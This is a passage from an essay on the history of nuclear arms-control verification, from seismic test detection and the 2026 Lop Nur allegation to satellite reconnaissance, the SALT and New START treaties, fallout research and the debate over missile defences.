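Many senators had other reasons to vote no. The United States planned to maintain its warheads through computer simulation and laboratory experiments, and three former senior officials, including Henry Kissinger, wrote that the programme was too young to judge. Senator John Warner wanted its success established "beyond any reasonable doubt". Sykes believed that many supposedly undecided senators had already made up their minds, and that arguments about verification and warhead reliability had long stood in for a larger argument about how to keep the country safe. The hearings support his view, since only one witness, the CIA's deputy director, dealt specifically with verification, and he testified in secret. A more sensitive network is unlikely to have won over the 19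 extra senators the treaty needed.

In *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), a National Academies committee judged that, with the monitoring system fully working, no country could be confident of hiding an underground explosion larger than one or two kilotons. According to Liang, the Academies' 2012 committee thought that secret tests under 100 tons could help a country with warhead safety and simple low-yield weapons, and that tests between 100 tons and one kiloton could help it improve warhead designs. No president has obtained a second Senate vote on the treaty.

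### The Lop Nur allegation

At the Geneva disarmament conference on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of secret nuclear testing. He said China had conducted a "yield-producing nuclear test on June 22 of 2020" (Michigan Public, 2026), had used decoupling to conceal its testing, and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. The State Department had previously raised only concerns. One of these, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, was that China blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors.

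His colleague Christopher Yeaw presented seismic evidence on 17 February. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, which Yeaw placed at Lop Nur, China's main test site, about 720 kilometres away. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Yeaw would not estimate the yield or say whether the United States had other intelligence (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). According to ThePrint, the station, PS23, belongs to the treaty's network, so the CTBTO had the same recording.

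The CTBTO's account of that recording changed. On the day of the accusation, Floyd (2026) said in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question, and that closer analysis had not changed this finding. On 17 February, Floyd (2026) disclosed that the system had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-ton benchmark, and he said that the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

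The two statements are just about compatible, but the first sounded like a denial and the second meant that nobody knew. In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Osugi (2026) calls the reason for the change unclear and speculates that American officials had been in touch with the CTBTO. The organisation had also raised expectations in October 2025, when Floyd (2025) promised in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". On 23 February 2026, in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, Floyd (2026) told the Geneva conference that today's technology could not determine the origin of everything the system registers. In the Lop Nur case, the network had detected something it could not identify.

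The locations also do not fully match the accusation. Yeaw described a single explosion at the test site, but the CTBTO's coordinates are more than 100 kilometres from the site, according to Osugi, and about 60 kilometres from each other. The mismatch does not refute Yeaw, because seismologists cannot locate a faint event precisely from one station.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, independently found a small signal from the region. Its compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves, the sideways motion that a slipping fault produces. Explosions often show that pattern, but earthquakes can too, especially when seismologists have data from only one good station. NORSAR said that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. A magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur in February 2022 produced a signal about 100 times stronger than this one. *The 27 February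 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) used recordings of that event from several distances in central Asia, which resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past tests.

NORSAR estimated that an ordinary explosion of 3 to 15 tons would have produced the 2020 signal. The National Academies expected cavities in hard rock to weaken signals by a factor of 20 to 40, so an explosion in such a cavity would have needed a yield of 60 to 600 tons. With the factor of 70 measured in salt, the upper end would be about a kiloton. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the area suitable for decoupling because the site lies in a salt lake. The figures for rock seem more relevant because China's known underground tests there were in granite and other rock. Sykes had also listed western China among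 the regions too dry to hollow out salt with water.

The same faint recording could thus have come from an earthquake, a small chemical blast or a nuclear test of several hundred tons. Decoupling would explain the weak signal, but suggesting it makes the accusation harder to check, because almost any tremor could be a muffled test of some size. Radioactive debris would be direct evidence, but Osugi found no announcement that anyone had detected any.

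Satellite images were inconclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared pictures of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They note that the test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site or left no visible trace. They also suggest that American experiments with buried chemical explosives between 2021 and 2023 might have helped analysts reinterpret the old data, which would explain the government's new certainty.

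China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno mentioned this just before making his charge. The timing of the charge is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence about what happened in 2020. China also has motives to test, since it is expanding its arsenal and has data from only 45 acknowledged tests, against more than 1,000 for the United States.

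If the treaty were in force, the United States could demand an explanation from China and request an on-site inspection. The negotiators of the 1990s settled the rules for such inspections, which the experts of 1958 had left open. At least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve an inspection, and the inspected area may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres and stretch no more than 50 kilometres in any direction. The CTBTO's two locations are too far apart to fit into one such area. Inspectors would also need to arrive soon after the event, because the radioactive gases that leak from a test decay within weeks or months, but the public accusation came more than five years after the event.

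Nobody has since published evidence that decides the case. The CTBTO's *Press Releases* list no further statement on it between February and July. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground, which the Energy Department said was meant to improve detection of low-yield tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the explosion as an imitation of the technique China is accused of using. Measurements from it may show more clearly what a muffled explosion looks like, but the 2020 recordings will still come from only one station.

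### Searching old recordings for smaller events

Conventional detection software looks for a sudden rise in the energy of a recording, whatever the shape of the signal. Waveform cross-correlation instead compares the recording with a template, the signal of an earlier event from the same area. For a template *x* and an equally long stretch of recording *y*, both varying around zero, the measure of similarity is

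*C* = Σ *xᵢyᵢ* ÷ √(Σ *xᵢ*² × Σ *yᵢ*²)

*C* equals 1 when the template and a stretch of the recording have exactly the same shape, even if one is far weaker. The computer slides the template along the recording and marks each place where *C* stands out from the background. It then checks whether detections at different stations could have come from one source.

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) applied this method to the treaty network's data for a wide region around Lop Nur, using 76 earlier events as templates. Kitov says it can lower the detection threshold by a factor of ten. The CTBTO's reviewed bulletin lists one event in the region for 21 to 23 June 2020, an earthquake that occurred more than an hour after the alleged test and was too strong to be confused with it. Kitov's search produced 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June.

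None of the 30 events has been identified as a nuclear test. Automatic processing detected them, and no analyst had reviewed them. Kitov attributes most of them to mining and other industry, because 20 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. and they clustered in places with a history of activity. When he did the work, he knew the date of the alleged test but not the time, so he did not single out a matching event. The method relies on templates from earlier events, so it could miss a test in a place with no earlier event nearby.

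In his result, a lower threshold raised the number of events that someone might have to explain over three days from one to as many as 30. By the 1962 estimates, the number of earthquakes would grow eleven- to thirteenfold if the threshold dropped from magnitude 4 to 2.75. Quarry blasts add more events, and because they are explosions, comparing compression and shear waves does not rule out a nuclear test as easily as it does for earthquakes.

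Lower detection thresholds still make cheating harder, because a state must keep its tests smaller and learns less from each. But under a treaty that bans tests of any size, some will always be too small to detect. The experts of 1958 argued about five kilotons, American officials in 1997 about the equivalent of 50 tons, and governments in 2026 about a signal equivalent to 3 to 15 tons.

Seismology offers little help with explosive yields below about one ton. The nuclear powers generally take "zero yield" to mean that an experiment may not produce a self-sustaining chain reaction, although the treaty does not define the term. These experiments use chemical explosives to compress plutonium, usually inside a steel vessel in a tunnel. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that inspectors measure the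 gamma rays coming through the vessel wall weeks or months afterwards. A larger yield leaves more fission products in the debris. But the readings also depend on how much plutonium the experimenters used, how thick the vessel is and how long ago the experiment took place, and inspectors may not know any of these.

The researchers therefore simulated 6.6 million combinations of these conditions and added random noise to each in ten different ways, producing 66 million gamma spectra. From every usable spectrum they calculated the strength of 82 fission-product signals relative to one from plutonium. They trained a program built from many small decision trees to predict whether the yield had exceeded a chosen limit. With the limit at one kilogram of TNT, it was right more than 95 per cent of the time even for yields within 100 grams of the limit. A second version estimated the yield itself,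 with an average error of 12.4 per cent.

With the limit at 10 kilograms, the program wrongly cleared 2 per cent of 13-kilogram tests and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of lawful 9-kilogram tests. It also performed poorly in conditions outside the range of its training data. All the accuracy figures come from simulated tests, and the team does not expect governments to release real measurements.

Access is a bigger obstacle than accuracy. The simulations place the detector 20 centimetres from the vessel, so China, Russia and the United States would each have to let foreign inspectors that close to a weapons experiment. They might accept this more easily if the program reported only whether the yield was above or below a limit, since that would reveal less than an estimate of the yield. Even a perfect estimate would not show directly whether a chain reaction had sustained itself, because an experiment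 can produce a very small yield in either case.

For this reason de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggest that a limit on yield might work better than the present zero-yield rule. Before governments settled on zero, the United States proposed a limit of 1.8 kilograms and Britain one of 45. If the United States insists on testing, Rodgers and Bermudez suggest a far higher limit, perhaps 500 tons, with open monitoring. Inspectors could check a one-kilogram limit only from beside the test vessel, while the existing network could check a 500-ton limit from abroad, unless the tester muffled the explosion by decoupling. But a 500-ton limit would legalise tests that the National Academies thought useful for improving warheads, and a state that wants to prevent those tests would have little reason to accept it.

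## Satellite reconnaissance and the SALT agreements

Governments that wanted to limit missiles first needed a way to see them, because a missile in its silo, unlike a nuclear test, sends out no waves that instruments in other countries can record. In the late 1950s the United States had no way to see Soviet missiles, and its estimates of Soviet forces were badly wrong.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and Khrushchev later claimed that his factories were mass-producing the missiles. American U-2 spy planes flew 24 missions over the country before Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960, but the planes never found an ICBM base.

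*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, describes how analysts tried to estimate Soviet missile deployments they could not see. Because Soviet engineers kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, the analysts assumed that the army would deploy it widely. But the SS-6 needed huge support facilities and could not hold its fuel for long, so Moscow deployed only four launchers and worked on a smaller successor. The table compares the forecasts that American agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis established.

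| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Main forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Judging by American experience, a Soviet force of 500 missiles would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, but analysts had seen no sign of work on that scale. An inter-agency group examined about 95 suspected launch sites in early 1960 and could confirm only the test range. The Air Force concluded that American intelligence was missing the evidence. The next estimate, in August, had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter think served the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force gave the highest forecast, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Agencies' interpretations of the uncertain seismic data of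 1959 had also tended to match their interests.

### What Corona could see

Eisenhower approved a photographic satellite called Corona in February 1958. When its camera had used up its roll of film, the satellite dropped the film in a capsule, which came down by parachute over the Pacific until an aircraft hooked it in mid-air. Engineers needed 13 attempts before everything worked. According to *CORONA*, an account by the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs American spy satellites, the first successful mission, on 18 August 1960, photographed 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory. That is about a fifth of the country, and more than all the U-2 flights together had covered.

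The first pictures had a resolution of about 40 feet, so objects much smaller than that blurred into their surroundings. Later cameras improved this to between 5 and 7 feet. An American Minuteman silo is about 25 feet across, so the first camera could not have shown the hole, but the last could have shown it clearly. Builders also had to dig out some 40,000 cubic feet of earth for each silo, and they needed roads, fences and heavy vehicles. Analysts could often recognise a missile base from these signs long before they could see a missile.

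By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the estimate later published by the State Department, explains why analysts now trusted the lack of evidence for more launchers. They had good coverage of more than half of the areas where bases were most likely, and many suspected sites had turned out to be empty. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

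The CIA's *About CORONA* credits the photographs with ending the missile gap within months. Parkinson and Potter more convincingly credit a combination of three kinds of evidence. An explosion at the test range in October 1960 eventually revealed that the Soviet Union was working on a second missile. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, reported that the gap was a hoax. Satellites photographed the new bases that summer. In June 1961, ten months after the first film came back, the main estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. In September the Air Force still estimated about 50.

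The National Reconnaissance Office's *The GAMBIT and HEXAGON Programs* describes two later kinds of satellite. Gambit, first launched in 1963, took close-up pictures of chosen targets, and Hexagon searched wide areas from 1971. *Declassified US Spy Satellites from Cold War Land in Ohio* gives their resolution as 2 to 3 feet.

### Counting without inspectors

Satellites gave the United States much of what it had wanted from inspectors without requiring the Soviet Union to let anyone in. Moscow objected at first, and in 1962 it proposed that the United Nations outlaw spying from space. It dropped the demand the next year, by which time it had its own photographic satellites. From then on each side could see the other's bases without asking permission for each visit, so they did not have to repeat the quarrel over inspection quotas that had blocked a full test ban.

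But good pictures were not enough to produce an agreement. By October 1963, according to a later estimate in the U.S. State Department records, analysts had located 18 Soviet ICBM complexes with about 220 launchers finished or under construction. The proposed freeze on missile numbers still failed the following year. As the first section explained, Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success of SALT to satellites. That explanation works better if it includes a change in what the United States asked for. The 1964 proposal covered missile production, which was hidden inside factories, while the 1972 agreement covered launchers, which satellites could count. The Soviet Union had also caught up in numbers by then.

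The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Both governments had come to see limits on missile defences as useful, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defence sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors per site. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, stopped construction of new ICBM launchers for five years. It also capped submarine launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

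Article V of the Interim Agreement and Article XII of the ABM Treaty contain almost the same three rules. The first requires each party to check compliance with the "national technical means of verification at its disposal", which made spying from orbit a recognised part of the agreement. The second bans interference with the other party's means, which protected satellites from attack or jamming. The third bans "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", such as new covers designed to hide silos, but allows existing construction practices to continue. Neither text mentions satellites, because the United States still treated their existence as secret. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, privately called them "the primary means of verification for SALT" in a 1972 speech that The Space Review quotes, but President Carter was the first to acknowledge them publicly, in 1978.

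The agreements also set up a commission where the two sides could discuss doubts in private. In 1973 American analysts spotted new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases, which would have broken the agreement if they were for missiles. Soviet officials said the silos were underground control centres, and after watching them for several years the Americans agreed. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that American crews had put over Minuteman silos during building work, and the United States made the shelters smaller. Both disputes were over facts, and the two governments could settle them because they wanted the agreement to last.

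### Why multiple warheads escaped

Satellites can count missile silos and the launch tubes on submarines, but they cannot count missiles in a warehouse or tell whether a missile in a closed silo carries one warhead or three. SALT I limited silos and launch tubes, but not stored missiles or warheads. Mayhew and colleagues add a military reason for leaving out stored missiles, which is that the treaties were meant to prevent a surprise attack and a stored weapon could not be used in one.

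The omission mattered because both countries were developing MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. During the 1970s the United States put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and typically ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. This placed about 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers, and it was legal because the number of launchers did not change.

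The satellites were probably not to blame for this, because a ban on flight-testing MIRVs would have been reasonably easy to monitor from outside in 1969, at least until one side had finished its tests. Nobody would rely on a MIRV without testing it in flight. During a test, radars and ships could track the warheads as they separated, and radio receivers could pick up the missile's signals.

The two sides' offers in spring 1970 suggest that neither wanted a MIRV ban on terms the other could accept. The United States had been testing MIRVs since 1968. It proposed to ban testing and deployment, which would have kept the Soviet Union behind, but insisted on on-site inspection, which it knew Moscow would refuse. The Soviet Union, which had not tested any MIRVs, proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, so that it could catch up. In June the United States began deploying missiles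 with MIRVs. Henry Kissinger, who had run the talks for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs.

SALT I did not limit heavy bombers, even though they are easy to count from above because they are large and stand in the open. The United States had several times as many as the Soviet Union and did not want to give up its lead. This is also evidence that visibility alone did not decide which weapons were limited.

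SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, finally dealt with MIRVs by using a counting rule. Once either side had tested a missile type with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted as a MIRV launcher, whatever it held, so the rule did not require inspectors. Each country could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers at first and 2,250 later. No more than 1,200 of these could be launchers for MIRVed missiles, and no more than 820 of those could be on land.

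A cap is easier to monitor than a ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when hundreds are legal, and American instruments had improved since 1970. Even so, the rule shows that governments could limit what satellites could not see once they wanted to. The 1970 attempt seems to have failed mainly because governments did not want a limit. Verification became the bigger obstacle afterwards, because no satellite could confirm that a country had removed tested warheads from its missiles.

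### Coded signals and the loss of Iran

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its acceleration, fuel use and other functions to its engineers. American listeners used these signals, called telemetry, to work out how much weight a Soviet missile could carry and how many warheads it released. SALT II made telemetry more important because it allowed each side only one new type of ICBM and treated an old missile as new if its size or carrying capacity changed by more than 5 per cent. Photographs could not reveal so small a change in carrying capacity.

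In the 1970s Soviet engineers began to encrypt some of their telemetry. SALT II allowed encryption in general but prohibited it "whenever such denial impedes verification". This compromise was awkward because the state doing the monitoring had secrets to protect. To complain that a coded channel impeded verification, the United States had to say which measurements it needed, and so reveal what it had been able to intercept. The Reagan administration charged in January 1984 that Soviet encryption violated SALT II, in the same report that accused Moscow of probably breaking the 150-kiloton test limit.

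The Iranian revolution caused a more sudden problem. By March 1979 the United States had lost its listening posts in northern Iran, which had picked up signals from the early part of flights from Tyuratam, the main Soviet test range. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, said it would take about a year to recover enough capability to monitor SALT II. Stansfield Turner, the CIA director, reportedly told senators that full replacement would take until 1984. The two statements were compatible, because monitoring the treaty did not require replacing everything that had been lost, but opponents of the treaty made good use of the later date. John Glenn, a Democratic senator and former astronaut, made his support conditional on a solution.

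The loss did not affect the counts of silos, submarines or bombers, and the Senate's intelligence committee concluded that autumn that the treaty would on balance make Soviet forces easier to monitor. It is uncertain whether this finding would have persuaded enough senators. Many objected to the treaty itself, especially the large Soviet missiles it permitted. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone the vote, which never took place. Both countries nevertheless broadly observed the limits until 1986. The United States also set up new listening posts in western China, with Chinese cooperation, to watch the same test ranges.

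### Why inspectors came back

Satellites had made it possible to limit weapons that stay in one place or take years to build. By the 1980s both governments also wanted to limit weapons that were harder to monitor by satellite. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty of 1987 moved on trucks, so both sides had to accept inspectors. START I, signed in 1991, limited each country to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, the first limit on total warheads. Its inspection protocol runs to 74 pages. The treaty also ended the quarrel over telemetry by requiring each side, with narrow exceptions, to broadcast its test data without encryption and hand over the recordings.

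Mayhew and colleagues describe how declarations, satellites and inspections support one another. Each side declares where its weapons are and reports every move. The other side checks those declarations against satellite images and sends inspectors at short notice to a sample of sites. A side that cheats then has to hide the weapons and also keep its false records consistent for years. Such an arrangement would have been hard to imagine in 1972. Moscow's position changed under Gorbachev, as it did in the dispute over test yields, and better sensors do not explain the change.

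New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile, and the host country removed its nose and covered the warheads with a cloth or a hard shell. The inspectors counted the bumps and compared the total with the number the host had declared.

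Critics thought this was too weak. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* quotes John Bolton, a former under secretary of state, who complained that the United States had lost START I's rules on inspections, telemetry and the monitoring of production. He added that verification matters more when there are fewer warheads. He spoke before the details were public, and the final treaty kept inspections and a small exchange of telemetry. But his second point is sound, because the same number of hidden warheads is a larger share of a smaller total.

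### The end of New START

Russia suspended its part in New START in February 2023. Vladimir Putin complained that the West wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia while still trying to get into its nuclear facilities. In September 2025 he offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. His foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that negotiations were unnecessary and that Washington only had to state that it would not exceed the limits. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) calls the offer a serious departure from Russia's earlier position. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

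Putin offered to observe the limits for one year without inspections, which suggests that inspectors' access was a large part of Russia's objection. This is weak evidence, though, because he gave up little by making a short-term promise that no inspectors would check.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. It concludes that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. The SALT agreements only partly fit this conclusion, because both sides felt vulnerable but relied on satellites out of distrust.

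### Inspections without inspectors

Three months before New START expired, Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed returning to SALT-style verification with better satellites. Russia and the United States would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data and make their nuclear forces easier for each other's satellites to observe. Morić and Korda call this "cooperative technical means". They wrongly state that SALT I and SALT II provided for short-notice inspections, when both relied on national technical means alone, but their plan does not depend on that claim.

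The watching side would name a silo and a time, and the owner would open the silo door as a satellite passed. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry large painted codes. To show how many warheads a missile carried, its crew would take off the nose cone so satellites could see them. At storage sites, the owner could lay sand or metal chains across the roads, so a truck carrying warheads would leave a mark that satellites could find later.

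AI would do much of the routine searching. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and measure the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. But their images are hard to read, and people would struggle to get through large numbers of them. Morić and Korda show an algorithm that finds, classifies and counts aircraft on radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. When the algorithm found a bomber, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to read the code. Other software would compare successive radar passes and alert analysts to disturbed ground.

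Remote checks might also be more frequent, because nobody has to host a foreign team. Suppose a country secretly puts extra warheads on one missile in ten, and the other side picks missiles to check at random. Ten checks a year, the number of visits New START allowed to bases with deployed missiles, would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile, and thirty would have about a 96 per cent chance. If only one missile in fifty were overloaded, the chances would fall to 18 and 45 per cent. These figures assume that the owner cannot remove the extra warheads between the request and the satellite's pass.

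That assumption is one of the weaker parts of the plan. Satellites follow predictable orbits, and loading a large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, so a cheat could do the work between passes unless they came more often than every 12 hours. Commercial satellite images may also not be sharp enough. In one image with a resolution of 30 centimetres, which showed a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were missile canisters or protective seals. Government satellites can probably do better, since a secret picture that President Trump published in 2019 had a resolution of about 10 centimetres or finer.

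Morić and Korda argue that their system could provide as much transparency as New START did, but concede that at first it would be less likely to detect cheating. The concession is easier to believe. Their best evidence is an American assessment of January 2025, made long after inspections had stopped, which found with high confidence that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the limits. This supports the claim that satellites can detect a large build-up, but it is much weaker evidence that they can detect a few dozen extra warheads, the kind of violation that worried Bolton. Fifty extra warheads would be about 3 per cent of the New START limit and would be unlikely to change the military balance between two countries that each have more than a thousand.

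Russia may still find the plan too intrusive. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked bombers parked in the open at several Russian bases, including Dyagilevo. Commercial satellites already photograph those aircraft, so an attacker would learn little more from painted codes. But a government that has just lost bombers may not want to make the rest easier to find.

China would be a harder case. In 2021, researchers using public sources discovered 320 new Chinese missile silos (Korda, 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). The discovery did not show how many of the silos held missiles or how many warheads each missile carried, and China has so far refused to exchange data that would let outsiders check. AI can search far more images than human analysts, but it cannot tell a real warhead from a dummy if the two look the same from above.

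## Fallout and missile-defence research that changed what governments wanted

Research on radioactive fallout and missile defence could give governments a reason to want an agreement, whereas better seismometers and cameras only made agreements easier to check. The fallout research suggested that nuclear tests were harming the public, and the missile-defence research suggested that a new defence might leave the country that built it no safer.

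### Fallout and the pressure to stop testing in the air

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded Bravo, a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Richards and Zavales recount that its fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Later that year debris from a Soviet test fell on part of Japan. Physicians and biologists who knew the long-term effects of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs warned that testing would spread radioactive material worldwide and that repeated doses could cause genetic damage. In February 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission published a report on fallout, which many critics attacked as a biased defence of testing.

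The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Linus Pauling predicted that more people would die of cancer if nuclear testing continued. Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, argued that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did. Both could be right. To use an invented figure, if fallout gave everyone an extra one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal cancer, it would kill 30,000 of the 3 billion people alive in 1960, even though a heavy smoker's risk would be thousands of times greater. Doctors could not have distinguished those deaths from the millions caused by ordinary cancers, so the true figure was hard to establish. Even an exact figure would not have settled how many deaths from testing were acceptable.

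Much of the public worry concerned strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission with a half-life of about 29 years. It fell on pasture and passed into cows' milk, and because the body treats it like calcium, it ended up in children's bones and teeth. In 1958 scientists and other residents of St Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure it. Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, reported in *Science* in 1961 that strontium-90 levels had risen in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s. The survey measured exposure and did not show that any child had fallen ill. Its results came too late to explain the pause in testing that began in 1958, though they may have added to the pressure for the 1963 treaty.

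There is better evidence that alarm about fallout affected the first pause in testing. Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own proposals, such as sharing civilian nuclear technology, to a test halt. Protest at home and abroad forced him to take up the subject. Concern about fallout also delayed tests. Gerald Johnson, who ran tests for the Livermore laboratory, recalled crews waiting up to three weeks in 1956 for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable. These concerns encouraged Livermore to develop underground testing, which began with Rainier. Teller and Ernest Lawrence promoted a hydrogen bomb that would be "95 per cent clean", although it would have needed a very high yield relative to its fission trigger and would have had to explode very high in the atmosphere.

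Fallout research therefore gave governments a strong reason to move their tests underground, but a much weaker reason to stop testing. The 1963 treaty fits this reasoning closely, since it left underground testing legal. But we cannot tell from its terms how much fallout mattered compared with verification. A government worried about public health would have chosen almost the same treaty as one worried about cheating, because the debris that made atmospheric tests dangerous also made them easy to detect.

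### The technical case against missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radar to track incoming warheads and guide interceptors towards them. The United States started work on one in 1955 and had spent about $4 billion on missile-defence research by mid-1967. The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe explained to a general audience in the March 1968 issue of *Scientific American* why an attacker could defeat such a system with fairly simple measures.

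Decoys were the simplest countermeasure. Above the atmosphere, where there is no air resistance, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and the attacker can shape the two to look alike on radar. When they re-enter, air slows the balloons more than the warheads, so the defender can tell them apart, but by then there is very little time to shoot. To intercept earlier, the defender may have to fire at every balloon as well as every warhead.

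In an example with invented prices, an extra warhead, with its share of a missile, costs the attacker $10 million, and ten decoys cost another $1 million. Each interceptor costs $3 million and has a 70 per cent chance of hitting its target. The defender fires two at each object, for a 91 per cent chance of destroying it.

| Situation | Objects to shoot at | Interceptors needed | Cost to defender | Cost to attacker |
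|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead alone | 1 | 2 | $6 million | $10 million |
| Ten decoys, all convincing | 11 | 22 | $66 million | $11 million |
| Ten decoys, radar rejects nine | 2 | 4 | $12 million | $11 million |

The defender has the advantage until the attacker adds decoys, after which the defender must spend six times as much as the attacker. If radar can recognise nine decoys in ten, the two sides' costs are nearly equal. The case against missile defence therefore depended heavily on the technical judgement that radar could not reliably tell warheads from decoys. If that judgement was right, a state facing a new defence would find it cheaper to add warheads than to negotiate from weakness, and the defender's spending would have increased the threat it faced.

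Critics also feared that defences would make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200. An all-out attack would still get 800 through. But if one side struck first and destroyed 800 of the other's warheads, its defence could stop the 200 fired in return. Both governments would have a reason to strike first if they thought war was close.

These two objections are hard to reconcile, because a defence that cheap decoys can defeat will not protect the side that strikes first. They are consistent only if governments cannot be sure how well a rival's system works and prepare for the worst, as American planners were doing in 1966. That year, the Defense Science Board's *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* noted that Soviet defences had led the United States to speed up work on "pen-aids", the decoys and other devices that help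 warheads get through. The task force, which advised the Pentagon, thus had evidence of the reaction that Garwin and Bethe later warned about, yet it still thought the United States needed a defence of its own.

### The Pugwash meetings

In 1964 American scientists used the Pugwash Conferences, and the private conversations that grew out of them, to make the case to Soviet colleagues for a treaty limiting missile defences. The conferences, unofficial meetings on nuclear dangers, began in 1957 with money from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman. Before then, scientists from the two countries had almost no chance to discuss military questions with each other.

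The best evidence that they changed anyone's mind concerns the head of the Soviet delegation. Rani's essay *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, which relies mainly on research by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, finds that he was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who knew him attributed the change to the informal meetings in between. Two senior Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later argued for limits in Moscow.

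Soviet scientists could have read the same arguments in American journals, but the journals discussed what was good for the United States. In person, the Americans could explain why limits would also serve Soviet interests and answer objections over several meetings. The Soviet scientists needed some persuading because the Soviet military still planned to strike first if an American attack looked imminent, and missile defences could then stop the weakened American retaliation.

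Soviet leaders had several ways to learn what the scientists thought. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits and a military official in the same delegation spoke against them, and their disagreement attracted the leadership's attention. Soviet officials attended a smaller Soviet-American study group that December, and one regular participant worked for the KGB. But there is very little direct evidence that any scientist put the case for limits to Leonid Brezhnev or to the premier, Alexei Kosygin.

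### Kosygin's objections at Glassboro

When President Lyndon Johnson met Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, he had been waiting three months for the Soviet Union to begin the missile-defence talks it had said it was prepared to hold. Over lunch on 23 June, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained to Kosygin why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

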